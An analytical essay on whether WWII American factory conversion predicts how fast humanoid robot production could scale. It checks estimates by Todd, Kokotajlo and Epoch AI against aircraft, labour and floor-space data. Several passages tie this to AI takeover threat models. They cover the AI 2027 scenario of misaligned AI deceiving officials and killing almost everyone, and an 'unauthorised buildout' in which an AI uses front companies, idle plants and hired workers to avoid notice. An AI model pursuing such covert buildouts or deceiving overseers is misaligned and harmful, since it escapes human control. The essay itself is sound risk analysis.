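# How far wartime factory conversion predicts the scale-up of general-purpose robots

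## What is the comparison between wartime factories and robots meant to show?

During the Second World War, the United States switched much of its civilian industry to making weapons. Car companies built tanks, engines and bombers, and annual output of military aircraft grew almost sixteenfold in four years. Economic historians use the term "conversion" for switching existing factories, machines and workers from one product to another. Several writers on artificial intelligence now use the wartime example to argue that if robots became able to do most manual work, the world's car factories could switch to making them, and robot numbers could climb about as steeply as aircraft numbers did in the war. Whether that follows depends on what made the wartime conversion fast and how far the same conditions would apply to robots.

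### The American conversion, 1940 to 1945

American production of military aircraft rose almost tenfold while car factories were still making civilian cars, so the later halt in car-making cannot explain that early rise. *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the Army Air Forces' statistical digest, lists 255 military aircraft delivered by American plants in January 1940 and 2,464 in December 1941, the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

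Car production stopped quickly once the country was at war. On 1 January 1942 the federal Office of Production Management froze all car sales. On 16 January President Roosevelt replaced that office with the War Production Board, which regulated industrial output and decided who received metals, rubber and oil. Ford's last civilian V-8 came off the line on 10 February, according to The Henry Ford's museum caption *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration*, and by 22 February every manufacturer had stopped. *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, a short history for teachers, describes workers breaking the big machines out of their foundations with jackhammers and moving new ones in. They also tore out and rebuilt the conveyors, and sent half-finished car parts back to the steel mills for melting. Civilian car production did not resume until the second half of 1945.

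Clearing a factory floor took days or weeks, but reaching volume production took much longer. Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, the best-known case, delivered 24 B-24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. The plant was newly built, not converted from a car factory. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, notes that Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought.

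Across the industry, military aircraft output rose from 6,028 in 1940 to 95,272 in 1944. Output by weight rose even more, 45-fold, because the later aircraft were much larger. Floor space grew perhaps twelvefold and the workforce perhaps sixteenfold, so a good part of the increase came from adding workers and buildings. *The Production Record* nonetheless attributes most of the increase to new production techniques, above all the moving assembly line, which let unskilled workers do what skilled mechanics had done before.

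### General-purpose robots and AI takeover

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different manual tasks, whereas an ordinary industrial robot repeats a single task, such as welding the same seam. Most production plans assume a humanoid, a general-purpose robot shaped roughly like a person, which could in principle use tools and workplaces built for people.

Few humanoid robots exist so far. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with about 570,000 robotic arms. Most buyers wanted the humanoids for research or marketing, since they cannot yet do much useful work. Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026), so shipments would nearly double each year.

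The speed of this growth matters to arguments about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems seize control of the world from people. However capable an AI system is, it runs on chips that need electricity, cooling, repair and eventually replacement, and people do nearly all of that work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems with enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing their own population without human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she argues that AI systems would probably have to reach this point before they could drive humanity extinct, because killing everyone sooner would also kill the people who keep the power on.

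How long the robot buildout takes affects how long AI systems would keep needing people, and how much time people would have to notice trouble and act. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee sees less than a 10% chance of that within twenty. He expects it to take a further 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Part of their disagreement is about hardware. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids have adequate bodies and poor software, in which case a growing stock of usable bodies would already exist when the software became good enough. Lee doubts that the hands are good enough. He doubts even more that the robots would last, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth mass-producing.

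Where the argument relies on robots, it needs an estimate of how fast factories could make them, and the wartime comparison is meant to provide one. Cotra also allows for tiny self-replicating biological machines, and for a takeover that leaves some people alive to work under AI direction, neither of which would need a billion humanoids.

### A billion robots in five years

The best-known version of the estimate comes from *How quickly could robots scale up?* by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd starts with the wartime car companies and then compares weights. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg, and a robot weighs about 80 kg. If conversion wastes half the capacity, the same industry could produce some 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion, "perhaps in under 5 years". A billion such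 robots would weigh 80 million tonnes, about 160 times as much as all the military aircraft America built in 1944. Weight is a crude measure, since it treats a kilogram of car door like a kilogram of precision gearing. A commenter under the post made a similar objection, that cars are simple to build and robots are full of fine-tolerance joints. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* supports the comparison more, noting that a humanoid uses broadly the same kinds of parts as a car. Todd asks readers who know manufacturing to correct him, and warns that a single input, such as one type of sensor, could hold up production.

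Todd attaches two conditions. The robots must be able to replace human workers properly, at an hourly cost far below a wage, or there will not be enough demand for them. The car factories must also be usable. If they are not, he estimates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling, and he notes that in many years Tesla made more than twice as many cars as the year before.

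Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded to Todd by estimating a growth rate from the wartime comparison. He imagined the war happening again, with human managers in charge and everyone convinced that humanoid robots were the key to victory. From a quick look at the data, he judged that combat aircraft output had risen tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. This suggested to him that robot production might grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. He called these numbers wild guesses. Todd replied that they roughly agreed, but that five straight years of tenfold growth sounded like a lot, and that the war had not quite achieved it.

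"Not quite" is generous, because the bombers and fighters in *Aircraft and Equipment* add up to 2,883 combat aircraft in 1940 and 23,414 in 1942, an eightfold rise in two years, or a little less than a tripling each year. Over the next two years output only tripled. Kokotajlo's description of the history is not far off for the early phase, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. If robot production grew tenfold a year for two years and then doubled annually, as he says aircraft production did, ten thousand robots a year would become 8 million a year after five years, less than 1% of a billion.

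AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues, also cites the conversion of car plants to make planes and tanks. But in that scenario superintelligent AI manages the factories, which they expect to make conversion much faster than it was in the war. Wartime history can directly test only the claim that people running factories in more or less the ordinary way could raise robot production from tens of thousands a year to close to a billion in about five years.

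### What Epoch AI's demand shocks imply

Denain and Rivière studied more cases, and studied them more carefully. They looked for demand shocks, which are sudden, large rises in how much buyers want of a product, and compared how fast output of the product grew before and after each one. They measured growth with the annual production multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. A multiplier of 1 means output stayed flat, and 2 means it doubled. The last column below shows the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

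| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

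Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks accelerated growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases". The tanks, fighters and shells fit that range. Rubber, an industry that grew from almost nothing, is above it. The FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an on-board camera, are below it.

Denain and Rivière then multiply today's robot growth by the same factor, 1.4 to 2.2. For example, production of quadrupeds, the four-legged robots that firms buy for inspection and security, doubles about every ten months, which means it multiplies by about 2.3 each year. Multiplying 2.3 by 1.4 and by 2.2 gives roughly 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months, close to the five to eight they report.

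For humanoids, the result depends on the starting growth rate. Production has lately doubled every six months, an annual multiplier of 4. Starting from that rate, the same calculation gives an upper-end multiplier of 8.8 a year, not far below Kokotajlo's ten. Five years of growth at 8.8 would turn 16,000 humanoids into about 840 million, which is close to Todd's billion. Denain and Rivière consider the present trend anomalous, because the numbers are tiny and buyers mostly aren't putting the machines to work. They therefore assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when output is about 200,000 a year, and apply the shock from there. This gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year three years later. Their separate analysis of factory construction and parts supply lowers the figure further.

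Dividing one multiplier by the other also assumes that a shock scales up whatever growth was already under way. But US tanks and synthetic rubber reached almost the same growth rate, 4.47 and 4.65, although one had been growing fast and the other hardly at all. If the rate that industries reach under pressure carries over to humanoids, rather than the boost relative to past growth, the table supports no rate above 4.65 for them. Six cases are too few to tell which of the two carries over.

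Denain and Rivière say they don't know whether their cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robots. Machines that could do most manual labour might create far more demand than any of these shocks did, and draw in more capital. But they caution that wartime governments have the authority to redirect entire industries, which buyers in a market do not.

### Growth rates and starting sizes

Small differences in an annual rate become enormous over five years. Starting from Todd's 10,000 robots a year:

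| Output multiplies each year by | Source of the rate | Output after five years | Years to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Todd's case without car factories | 320,000 | 17 |
| 2.8 | US fighters | 1.7 million | 11 |
| 4.65 | US synthetic rubber | 22 million | 7.5 |
| 10 | Kokotajlo's guess | 1 billion | 5 |

Even the fastest case in Epoch's table leaves production at about a fiftieth of Todd's figure after five years. These rows also assume that the growth rate holds for all five years, but aircraft production grew more slowly each year. Total military aircraft output multiplied by 3.2 in 1941, 2.5 in 1942, 1.8 in 1943 and 1.1 in 1944. Fighter output multiplied by 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.6 in the same years. None of these fighter figures, from *Aircraft and Equipment*, reaches the 2.8 that Denain and Rivière give, presumably because they used a different series or a different period.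 Lower demand explains part of the 1944 slowdown, since by that summer the services could see that they would get the aircraft they needed and monthly output was already falling. It does not explain why growth slowed in 1942 and 1943, when the services still wanted every aircraft they could get.

Heavy bomber production shows how a small base inflates these growth figures. Factories delivered 61 bombers in 1940 and 2,615 in 1942, a 43-fold increase in two years. That increase reflects the start of an industry and doesn't indicate how fast an established one can grow. Over the following two years, output rose less than sixfold. A humanoid trend that runs from a few hundred units to a few thousand calls for the same caution.

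The result is also proportional to the starting number of robots. Five years of 2.8-fold annual growth gives 1.7 million robots from Todd's starting figure of 10,000, but 15 million from Bank of America's 90,000, even though the speed of conversion is the same.

Robot output might keep up a high multiplier for more years than wartime aircraft output did, which favours Todd and Kokotajlo. A multiplier tends to fall as an industry uses up the factories and workers that it can easily draw in, and robots start much further from that limit. Ten thousand humanoids weigh about 800 tonnes, while American military aircraft already came to 11,000 tonnes in 1940, and robots today could draw on the whole world's manufacturing base. But even if the slowdown came later, that would be no reason to expect a multiplier of ten, which total aircraft output did not reach in any year of the war.

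### Five conditions and two kinds of buildout

Wartime growth rates also depended on the circumstances of the war. Five of these recur in accounts of the American effort, and each may or may not have a counterpart for robots.

- Spare labour. The country began its buildup with slack: workers, machines and floor space that stood idle, so that weapons plants could use them without taking them from other output.
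- Halted civilian output. Before 1942 many small firms preferred their ordinary customers to munitions work, and as *The Production Record* recounts, aircraft makers struggled to find subcontractors until the government cut back car production.
- Contracts that moved risk to the state. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, for example, the government repaid the maker's allowed costs and added a fee set in advance, so a company could take on an unfamiliar product without betting its own money on the result.
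- Central command, including central allocation, in which a public authority decides which producers receive scarce materials and parts.
- Mature designs. Volume production needs a design freeze, the point at which a product's design is fixed so that tooling can go ahead. The Air Corps hoped to build its programme around a few proven models, though in practice the changes never stopped.

The two human-only estimates rely on different parts of this list, so they describe different economies even where they agree on the number. Kokotajlo imagines a society that treats robots as the key to winning a war, so he can more or less assume state contracts, central command and a halt to competing production. Todd relies on profit. He thinks early margins on robots could be as high as 90 to 99%, but concedes that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war.

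For takeover, it also matters who has agreed to the buildout. In an open, state-backed buildout, governments know about the factories and want them. AI 2027 depicts a buildout of this kind. The United States and China set up special economic zones for AI-run factories and waive the usual rules, investors put in trillions of dollars, and displaced workers arrive for the high salaries. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The AI systems have been misaligned all along, meaning that their goals differ from those their makers intended, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. Although the AI systems misled officials about their intentions, the officials knew about the factories and had consented to them, so the state used its powers to support the buildout.

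An unauthorised buildout is robot production that an AI system directs without the consent of those entitled to decide. Such a system could not ask a body like the War Production Board to stop car production or allocate it the available gears. It would have to buy parts and labour in competition with other buyers, presumably through front companies, and on a scale small enough to escape notice. A wartime growth rate might be informative about the factories in AI 2027, but applying it to an unauthorised buildout assumes help from governments that have not agreed to give it.

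## How much did idle workers and machines matter?

When the American buildout began in 1940, millions of unemployed people were available to hire. But machine tools (the lathes, grinders and milling machines that cut metal to shape) were scarce even before the country entered the war, and so were the skilled metalworkers who could set them up. An economy can have many idle workers and still lack the skills and machines its factories need.

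### The unemployed

The annual figures of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which cover civilians aged 14 and over, show how quickly unemployment fell:

| Year | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Civilians in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 8.1 million | 14.6% | 47.5 million |
| 1941 | 5.6 million | 9.9% | 50.4 million |
| 1942 | 2.7 million | 4.7% | 53.8 million |
| 1943 | 1.1 million | 1.9% | 54.5 million |
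| 1944 | 0.7 million | 1.2% | 54.0 million |

The Bureau counts people on federal work-relief projects as unemployed. Counting them as employed lowers the 1940 unemployment rate to about 10%, which is still high.

The unemployed supplied less than half of the extra workers and troops. From 1940 to 1944, unemployment fell by a little over 7 million, while civilian employment grew by more than 6 million and the armed forces by nearly 11 million. The rest came from population growth and from people who had not been looking for work. The number of women in the labour force rose from about 14 million to about 19 million.

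The United States also built most of its weapons after unemployment had largely disappeared. American factories made over 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and the end of the war, but had finished only one in twelve of them by Pearl Harbor (Field 2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*). By then the economy was close to full employment, according to Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*.

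Idle workers still helped at the start. Companies that hired them in 1940 and 1941 had already staffed part of their plants when the largest orders came. Aircraft output also grew fastest in 1941, when unemployment averaged almost 10%. Yet output more than quadrupled over the next two years, when nearly everyone who wanted a job had one.

### Skills and machine tools

Machine tools ran short first. Field writes that in December 1941 there was little or no rationing for consumers or producers except of machine tools. That shortage is hard to relieve quickly because making machine tools takes other machine tools and experienced machinists. General shortages followed in 1942, when manufacturers hoarded supplies and production kept stopping and starting.

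Companies could, however, run their existing machines for longer. Ilzetzki measured the share of a 24-hour, seven-day week that aircraft plants worked at full strength. The usual peacetime figure was about 35%, or 60 hours a week, and the median plant reached 52% at the end of 1942. Longer hours could therefore raise output by nearly half without new machines, though a plant can make that gain only once.

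Skilled craftsmen were scarce even where many people applied for work. Early in 1940 the Wright Aeronautical Corporation contracted to supply 1,000 aircraft engines a month, and it decided to build a new factory for them at Lockland, Ohio. The announcement brought many job applications, but the company could not find enough skilled craftsmen, according to *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*, a 1941 government case study by the Office of Production Management.

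The Depression helps to explain both facts, because it left people without work and companies with little reason to train apprentices. The War Manpower Commission's *More Production Through Training* (1943) refers to ten years of missing apprentice training that industry had to make up. An apprentice needed three or four years to become an all-round craftsman, so someone who started in 1940 would not qualify until 1943 or 1944. High unemployment therefore did not mean that the economy had spare skilled workers, whom an engine factory needed most.

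### Doing without craftsmen

Wright divided the craftsman's job into separate operations and taught each recruit one. Most operations allowed an error of only two ten-thousandths of an inch, about 5 micrometres. Recruits spent a week on blueprints, measuring instruments and shop mathematics, then three weeks learning a single machine. They qualified after another six to eight weeks on the production line beside an experienced operator. Ten to twelve weeks of training replaced three or four years, although each person could do only a small part of what a craftsman could.

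This method reduced the number of craftsmen a factory needed but still relied on some. Wright brought over 200 supervisors and other key staff to Lockland from its existing plants and chose 30 instructors from its best machinists. Together they amounted to about one experienced person for every 43 of the plant's planned 10,000 workers. Someone also had to work out how to divide each job into parts before anyone could teach them.

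High unemployment let Wright be selective about beginners. Its school for machine operators required a high-school or vocational diploma, and many trainees had at least two years of college. The company tested applicants for intelligence, temperament and mechanical ability. It did not pay trainees during the four-week course.

The case study describes a plant that was only starting up, and the government published it to encourage other companies to train people, so it is weak evidence of how well the method worked. In 1943 a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman found that Lockland had delivered defective engines. The committee's main complaint was about inspection, so its findings don't show how much hurried training was to blame.

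As the war went on, more of the newcomers were women, but Field doubts that they made the workforce less skilled. Employers prized women for electronics and small-parts assembly, and for jobs such as pulling cable through a fuselage, where a smaller body helped. Much of the experience men gained on civilian products lost its value anyway once the product changed.

Keeping workers was difficult too. Ilzetzki finds that the median aircraft plant lost about 5% of working hours to absence at the beginning of 1943 and about 7% by the end. Women were absent nearly twice as often as men, and many were working their first factory job while raising children without adequate childcare. Companies responded by paying for nurseries and buses, lobbying for housing, and offering prizes for attendance. They would have had less reason to do so in 1940, when they could have hired replacements instead.

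### Training Within Industry

In August 1940 the federal government set up a free programme called Training Within Industry to spread better training. The programme taught supervisors and managers, who then trained the operators. One course covered how to teach a newcomer a job, another how to improve the way people did a job, and a third how to manage and motivate workers. Each course took ten hours and was taught in groups of no more than ten. The programme had trained 1,750,650 people by the time it closed in 1945.

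Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, compared companies that received this training with others that applied and got none. Of 11,575 applicants, 6,056 received at least one course. The programme never had enough instructors, and each taught only one course in one small area, so Bianchi and Giorcelli argue that applicants missed out almost at random. Within a year, sales at the trained companies had risen by 5.3% and productivity by 6% relative to the untrained ones. The productivity gain reached 27% after ten years.

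Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in a comment also titled *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, reproduced the main findings and got similar results with other statistical methods. But they used data that Bianchi and Giorcelli had provided, so their checks could not rule out errors in the underlying records. At least one number in the 2021 working paper also looks wrong. Bianchi and Giorcelli report that the applicants employed 12 million people, or 40% of the manufacturing workforce in 1939. That implies 30 million manufacturing workers, about three times the federal count and nearly two-thirds of civilians at work in 1940. This may be a slip in a descriptive passage, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact size of the effects.

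Even taken at face value, the results imply that the programme contributed little to the early ramp-up. Only 8% of the trained companies had received a course before 1943, by which time annual aircraft output was already about eight times its 1940 level. A 6% productivity gain is useful, but small when output was doubling or tripling each year.

### Did wartime pressure raise productivity?

Economic historians disagree about whether American factories became better at turning labour and machines into goods during the war. They usually measure this by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If TFP rose a lot, output could have grown quickly without drawing on many idle workers and machines. If it fell, the extra weapons must have come from using more people, buildings and machines.

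In a 2022 book, the economist Alexander Field compares 1941 with 1948, treating both as peacetime years, and finds that total factor productivity in US manufacturing fell by 1.4% a year between them. It had risen by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) puts the fall between 1941 and 1944 at 3.7% a year. Field blames the sudden change in what factories had to make, along with shortages and stoppages.

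Field acknowledges that the wartime figures are less certain than the comparison of 1941 with 1948. About 40% of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no ordinary market price. He gives the example of a factory that stops making B-24 bombers and starts on the larger B-29. Costs fall as workers gain experience with the B-24, jump at the changeover, and then fall again. But the average B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. Whether productivity rose over the whole period depends on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, and there is no market price to measure that by.

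Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of this problem, but Field counts government-owned plants as capital and cannot adjust for how fully companies used them. A half-empty war plant would therefore lower his productivity figure for 1948. Robert Gordon, a prominent economist of American growth, remains sceptical of Field's conclusion.

Ethan Ilzetzki, of the London School of Economics, found that productivity rose inside aircraft plants. He used monthly reports from 61 plants making 83 models, which recorded the hours of labour in the last aircraft delivered each month. The government gave more orders to plants it expected to perform well, so a simple comparison would mislead. Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand for one plant's bombers, for example, from the number of bombers all the other plants were making, which depended mainly on military strategy and much less on any one plant's efficiency.

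*Learning by Necessity* estimates that a 1% rise in demand made a plant about a third of a percent more productive within a year. An earlier presentation of the paper (Ilzetzki, 2021) put the effect at 0.2%. After the same rise in demand, TFP grew about twice as much in plants that had less slack because they were already working long hours early in the war as it did in other plants. Plants with slack tended to use more of it, whereas the busiest ones had to find better methods.

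Among the busiest plants, those that had built more aircraft went on to adopt more mass-production techniques. They also passed more work to smaller feeder plants. Across the industry, the feeder plants' share of the hours of work that went into a typical aircraft rose from 10% to 30%. Some feeder plants were in places where workers were easier to find, so a company that seemed to be overcoming a labour shortage was sometimes drawing on spare workers in another town.

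Field and Ilzetzki could both be right. Ilzetzki tracks individual aircraft models within individual plants and compares the plants with one another. This shows whether a factory improved once it was making a given aircraft, but it leaves out most of the productivity lost in switching products, which is central to Field's account. A country could therefore get steadily better at making each weapon and still be less productive than when it made cars and refrigerators.

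Field argues that the rapid growth in weapons production depended on a huge supply of extra labour and capital, from either slack or civilian production. Ilzetzki's results show that a busy factory could still respond to new orders, but not that it could do so without more workers. Aircraft plants eventually produced about 3.5 times as many aircraft a month as in January 1942, using roughly 2.5 times as many hours of labour and 2.5 times as much floor space. Higher productivity helped, but most of the increase came from additional workers and buildings. Unemployment had almost disappeared, so many of those workers must have come from other jobs or from outside the labour force.

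### Who would staff the robot factories?

A robot buildout today would start with a much smaller share of the workforce unemployed than the American buildout did in 1940. In 2025 official unemployment was a little over 4% in the United States, about 6% in the European Union and about 5% in Chinese cities.

But assembling robots might not take many people. Based on battery and car factories, Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, after about 40,000 construction workers had built them. That range may be too low. Agility Robotics plans to have 500 staff in RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory, and with that many staff per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take almost 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people per square foot, which is reasonable,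 but nobody yet knows how many fewer.

Even 800,000 workers is a small number compared with the roughly 7 million Americans who were unemployed in 2025. The number of workers needed could start to matter at Todd's billion robots a year. If staffing grew in proportion to output, that would take 4 to 12 million workers based on the car and battery comparison, or nearly 80 million based on RoboFab's plans. These estimates leave out most of the people who would make the motors, gears and other parts.

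Most of the factory jobs would not require advanced skills, according to Denain and Rivière, and companies could train people while the factories were going up. Wright's experience supports this. Toolmakers and process engineers would be harder to find. Toolmakers make the dies and fixtures that shape and hold parts, and process engineers decide the order of operations and get a new line running reliably. Manufacturers in America and Europe have complained for years that they cannot hire enough skilled tradespeople. These complaints partly reflect the wages on offer, but higher wages would not produce an experienced toolmaker within a year.

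If robot factories needed the same proportion of experienced staff as Lockland, a workforce of 40,000 to 120,000 would need to include only about 1,000 to 3,000 experienced people. Car and electronics companies employ many more people than that with relevant skills, but they lack experience making these robots. Wright's key staff came from a company that already had thousands of people making aircraft engines, whereas the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The first large robot factories would have to develop their own experts before they could send any to the next ones. China is probably best placed to do this, since its robot makers, suppliers and customers already work close together.

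The equipment for making reducers could become a bottleneck like the one in machine tools, but operators' skill need not be the obstacle. Denain and Rivière point out that reducers need tolerances measured in micrometres. Newly trained workers at Lockland were expected to achieve that sort of precision.

### Empty car factories

Idle factory space is more plentiful than idle labour. China's car industry used a little over 70% of its capacity in 2024, according to official statistics. The American figure was broadly similar, and industry estimates for Europe were lower.

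Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles per square foot. Ten million humanoids a year would then need about 110 million square feet, the space car companies now use to make 11 million vehicles. If 30% of the world's car capacity is idle, it could produce nearly 40 million more cars a year, or about 35 million humanoids, without cutting current car production.

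That is an upper limit, because a car plant running at 70% of capacity doesn't usually have 30% of its building empty. It may be running fewer shifts or a slower line, and neither leaves room for a second product. A robot maker can install its equipment only where a plant or line has closed.

Todd's estimate is also hard to reach at the same density. If robot makers took over every car plant in the world, they would produce about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of his 840 million. The density is uncertain because it is calculated from 60% of RoboFab's target of 10,000 robots a year, and the factory currently makes only 150 to 500. A humanoid is much smaller than a car, so a well-developed factory might make many more in the same space. But to reach Todd's figure, factories would have to make about ten times as many robots per unit of floor space as Denain and Rivière assume, or about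 twenty times as many with his allowance for waste in conversion.

Converting idle plants would save the most time in Western countries. A new factory there typically takes two years or more to build, while an American car plant can refit its assembly lines in 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to switch its Louisville plant from combustion to electric vehicles, though a switch to robots might take longer because the product would change more. Chinese companies can build a new factory in 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint, so they would save little time by converting an old one.

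### Workers displaced by AI

AI might make many office workers available for other work before robots can do most manual jobs, as happens in AI 2027. The example of Wright's trainees suggests that many of these workers could learn to run a machine. Many of the trainees had been to college, and those with machine-shop experience had mostly gained it ten years earlier.

These recruits would relieve a shortage of operators, but factories making 10 million robots a year are unlikely to face one. They would matter more if output reached hundreds of millions a year. They would help less with the shortage of toolmakers, because an accountant who loses her job can learn one operation in twelve weeks but not the whole trade. AI would help more with that shortage if it could do the process engineering itself or coach novices through the difficult steps. Robots could eventually take over factory jobs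 too, but people would still have to build and run the first large factories.

An unauthorised buildout could also benefit from idle workers and machines, because using them does not require a government's permission. An AI system acting through front companies could lease a closed plant and hire unemployed people. It would have more trouble recruiting experienced toolmakers and robot engineers, because most of them already work for companies that would notice if they started to leave.

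## What did government orders achieve that buyers could not?

Any buyer with enough money can lease an idle plant or hire unemployed workers. By early 1942 the American government also wanted factories, metals and suppliers that were busy with civilian goods. To get them, it used legal powers that no private robot maker has, ordering companies to stop making cars and deciding which producers could have steel, copper and aluminium.

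### Defence orders and car sales in 1940 and 1941

In the autumn of 1940 William Knudsen, who had left the presidency of General Motors to help run the defence programme, called 69 car industry leaders together in Detroit. Time reported that President Roosevelt had just added 12,000 bombers to the programme and that Knudsen wanted the car companies to make parts for them. The companies accepted defence work but kept making cars, and in 1941 they built nearly 3.8 million, slightly more than in 1940.

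Each company had a good reason to keep making cars. Americans were earning again and wanted to buy them, and a company that converted while its rivals didn't would have lost customers to them. The government could offer more money for bomber parts, but it couldn't promise one car maker that the others would stop making cars too unless it was prepared to order them all to stop.

### Reuther's 500 planes a day

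Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers union, thought the car industry could make aircraft without giving up cars. In a radio speech in December 1940, he said that the industry was using only half of its capacity and could adapt the other half to planes (Reuther 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*). He added that its toolmakers, the most skilled machinists in the world, were partly idle. At the time, Wright Aeronautical could not find enough craftsmen for its engine factory in Ohio.

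The Congress of Industrial Organizations, the federation that included Reuther's union, took the plan to Roosevelt. Under the plan, factories would make 500 fighters a day after six months of preparation, or about 150,000 a year, according to the news report *SERIOUS STUDY*. The whole country made about 95,000 military aircraft of all kinds in 1944, its best year. Fighters are much smaller than the bombers in that total, but Reuther expected to reach his figure years earlier, with half of one industry.

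Auckland Star's *PLAN TOO AMBITIOUS?* (1941) lists three practical objections that officials had to the Reuther plan: there were too few machine tools, old or new, there was not enough aluminium, and the government had already assigned car plants to other defence work. A 1942 magazine article in the archive file *Debate; Reuther Plan* calls the figure of 500 aircraft a day ridiculous, because Detroit in late 1940 lacked some of the machine tools and skills needed to build them.

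The federation's letter to Roosevelt, in *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files*, describes using existing facilities with new tools and dies. Reuther had not claimed that unmodified car tools could make planes, so idle toolmakers mattered more to his plan than idle tools. But the new dies still needed presses, and engine parts needed precision grinders, which were scarce.

The plan also threatened the companies' control of their factories. Reuther wanted to pool machines, workers and floor space across the industry, whichever company paid for it. The Nation's *Time for Another Reuther Plan* says that car executives saw this as another attempt to weaken management. Their technical objections therefore served their interests, but could still have been right.

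The conversion of 1942 gave each side some support. Car companies became large weapons producers, so Reuther was right that they had a lot to offer. But they had to replace their big machines first, and Ford built its bombers in a new plant. Products closer to a car were much easier to make. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) point out in *The Paradox of Planning* that the army could take trucks almost directly from civilian lines. In March 1942 Reuther and Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, were still arguing in public over whether the industry had converted as fast as it could (*Debate; Reuther Plan*, 1942).

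The more closely a robot resembles a factory's old product, the larger the share of its tools the factory could reuse. A car company could probably keep its buildings, power supply, loading docks and some of its motor and electronics lines, but it would have little use for a press that stamps car doors.

### Closing the civilian lines

The federal government began to cut car production quotas in the late summer of 1941, and after Pearl Harbor it ended civilian car production. Because every company had to stop, none could lose customers to a rival that kept going. The order also meant that companies could no longer choose between a familiar, profitable product and an unfamiliar one.

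Government orders to stop making cars freed floor space and people. Managers no longer had cars to sell, and toolmakers no longer had to make dies for next year's models. Small suppliers that had preferred their ordinary customers now needed weapons work.

The materials used in civilian cars also mattered. The cars built in 1941 weighed roughly 1.4 tonnes each and more than 5 million tonnes in total, mostly steel. American mills were supplying about 55 million tonnes of carbon steel a year in late 1943, so civilian cars had used roughly a tenth as much, or more counting the scrap from cutting and stamping. Rubber was a more urgent problem, because every new car took five tyres and Japan was overrunning the plantations that had supplied nearly all of America's rubber.

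How much did the halt speed up weapons production? Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked for changes in the trend of munitions output and found that in most categories it began rising faster in January 1942. In constant prices, total munitions output was 3.7 times as high in 1942 as in 1941, and it grew much more slowly after that.

The halt in car production cannot have caused the change in January, because the car lines didn't close until February and then needed months of refitting. Plants that companies had started to build or equip in 1940 and 1941 are a better explanation. The closed car lines could have helped later in 1942 and in 1943, when the earlier plants alone might not have been enough. But Pearl Harbor also brought many new orders, and we cannot separate their effect from that of the halt using the output figures.

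During the Korean War, the United States tried to rearm while keeping civilian production healthy, which allows a rough comparison with the Second World War. Aircraft makers doubled their rate of output in about a year and a half, according to the Aerospace Industries Association. Its newsletter partly blamed shortages of metals and machine tools on the attempt to rearm and maintain civilian production at once. In the Second World War, aircraft output more than doubled in 1941 and again in 1942. This is only weak evidence that halting civilian production helped, because the association had an interest in getting metal ahead of other users and the Korean rearmament was much smaller.

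### Priority ratings

Closing car factories freed a great deal of steel and copper that had to be allocated. Since 1940 the government had tried to do this with priority ratings. An agency marked each contract with a letter and a number, starting at A-1, and manufacturers had to finish higher-rated work first.

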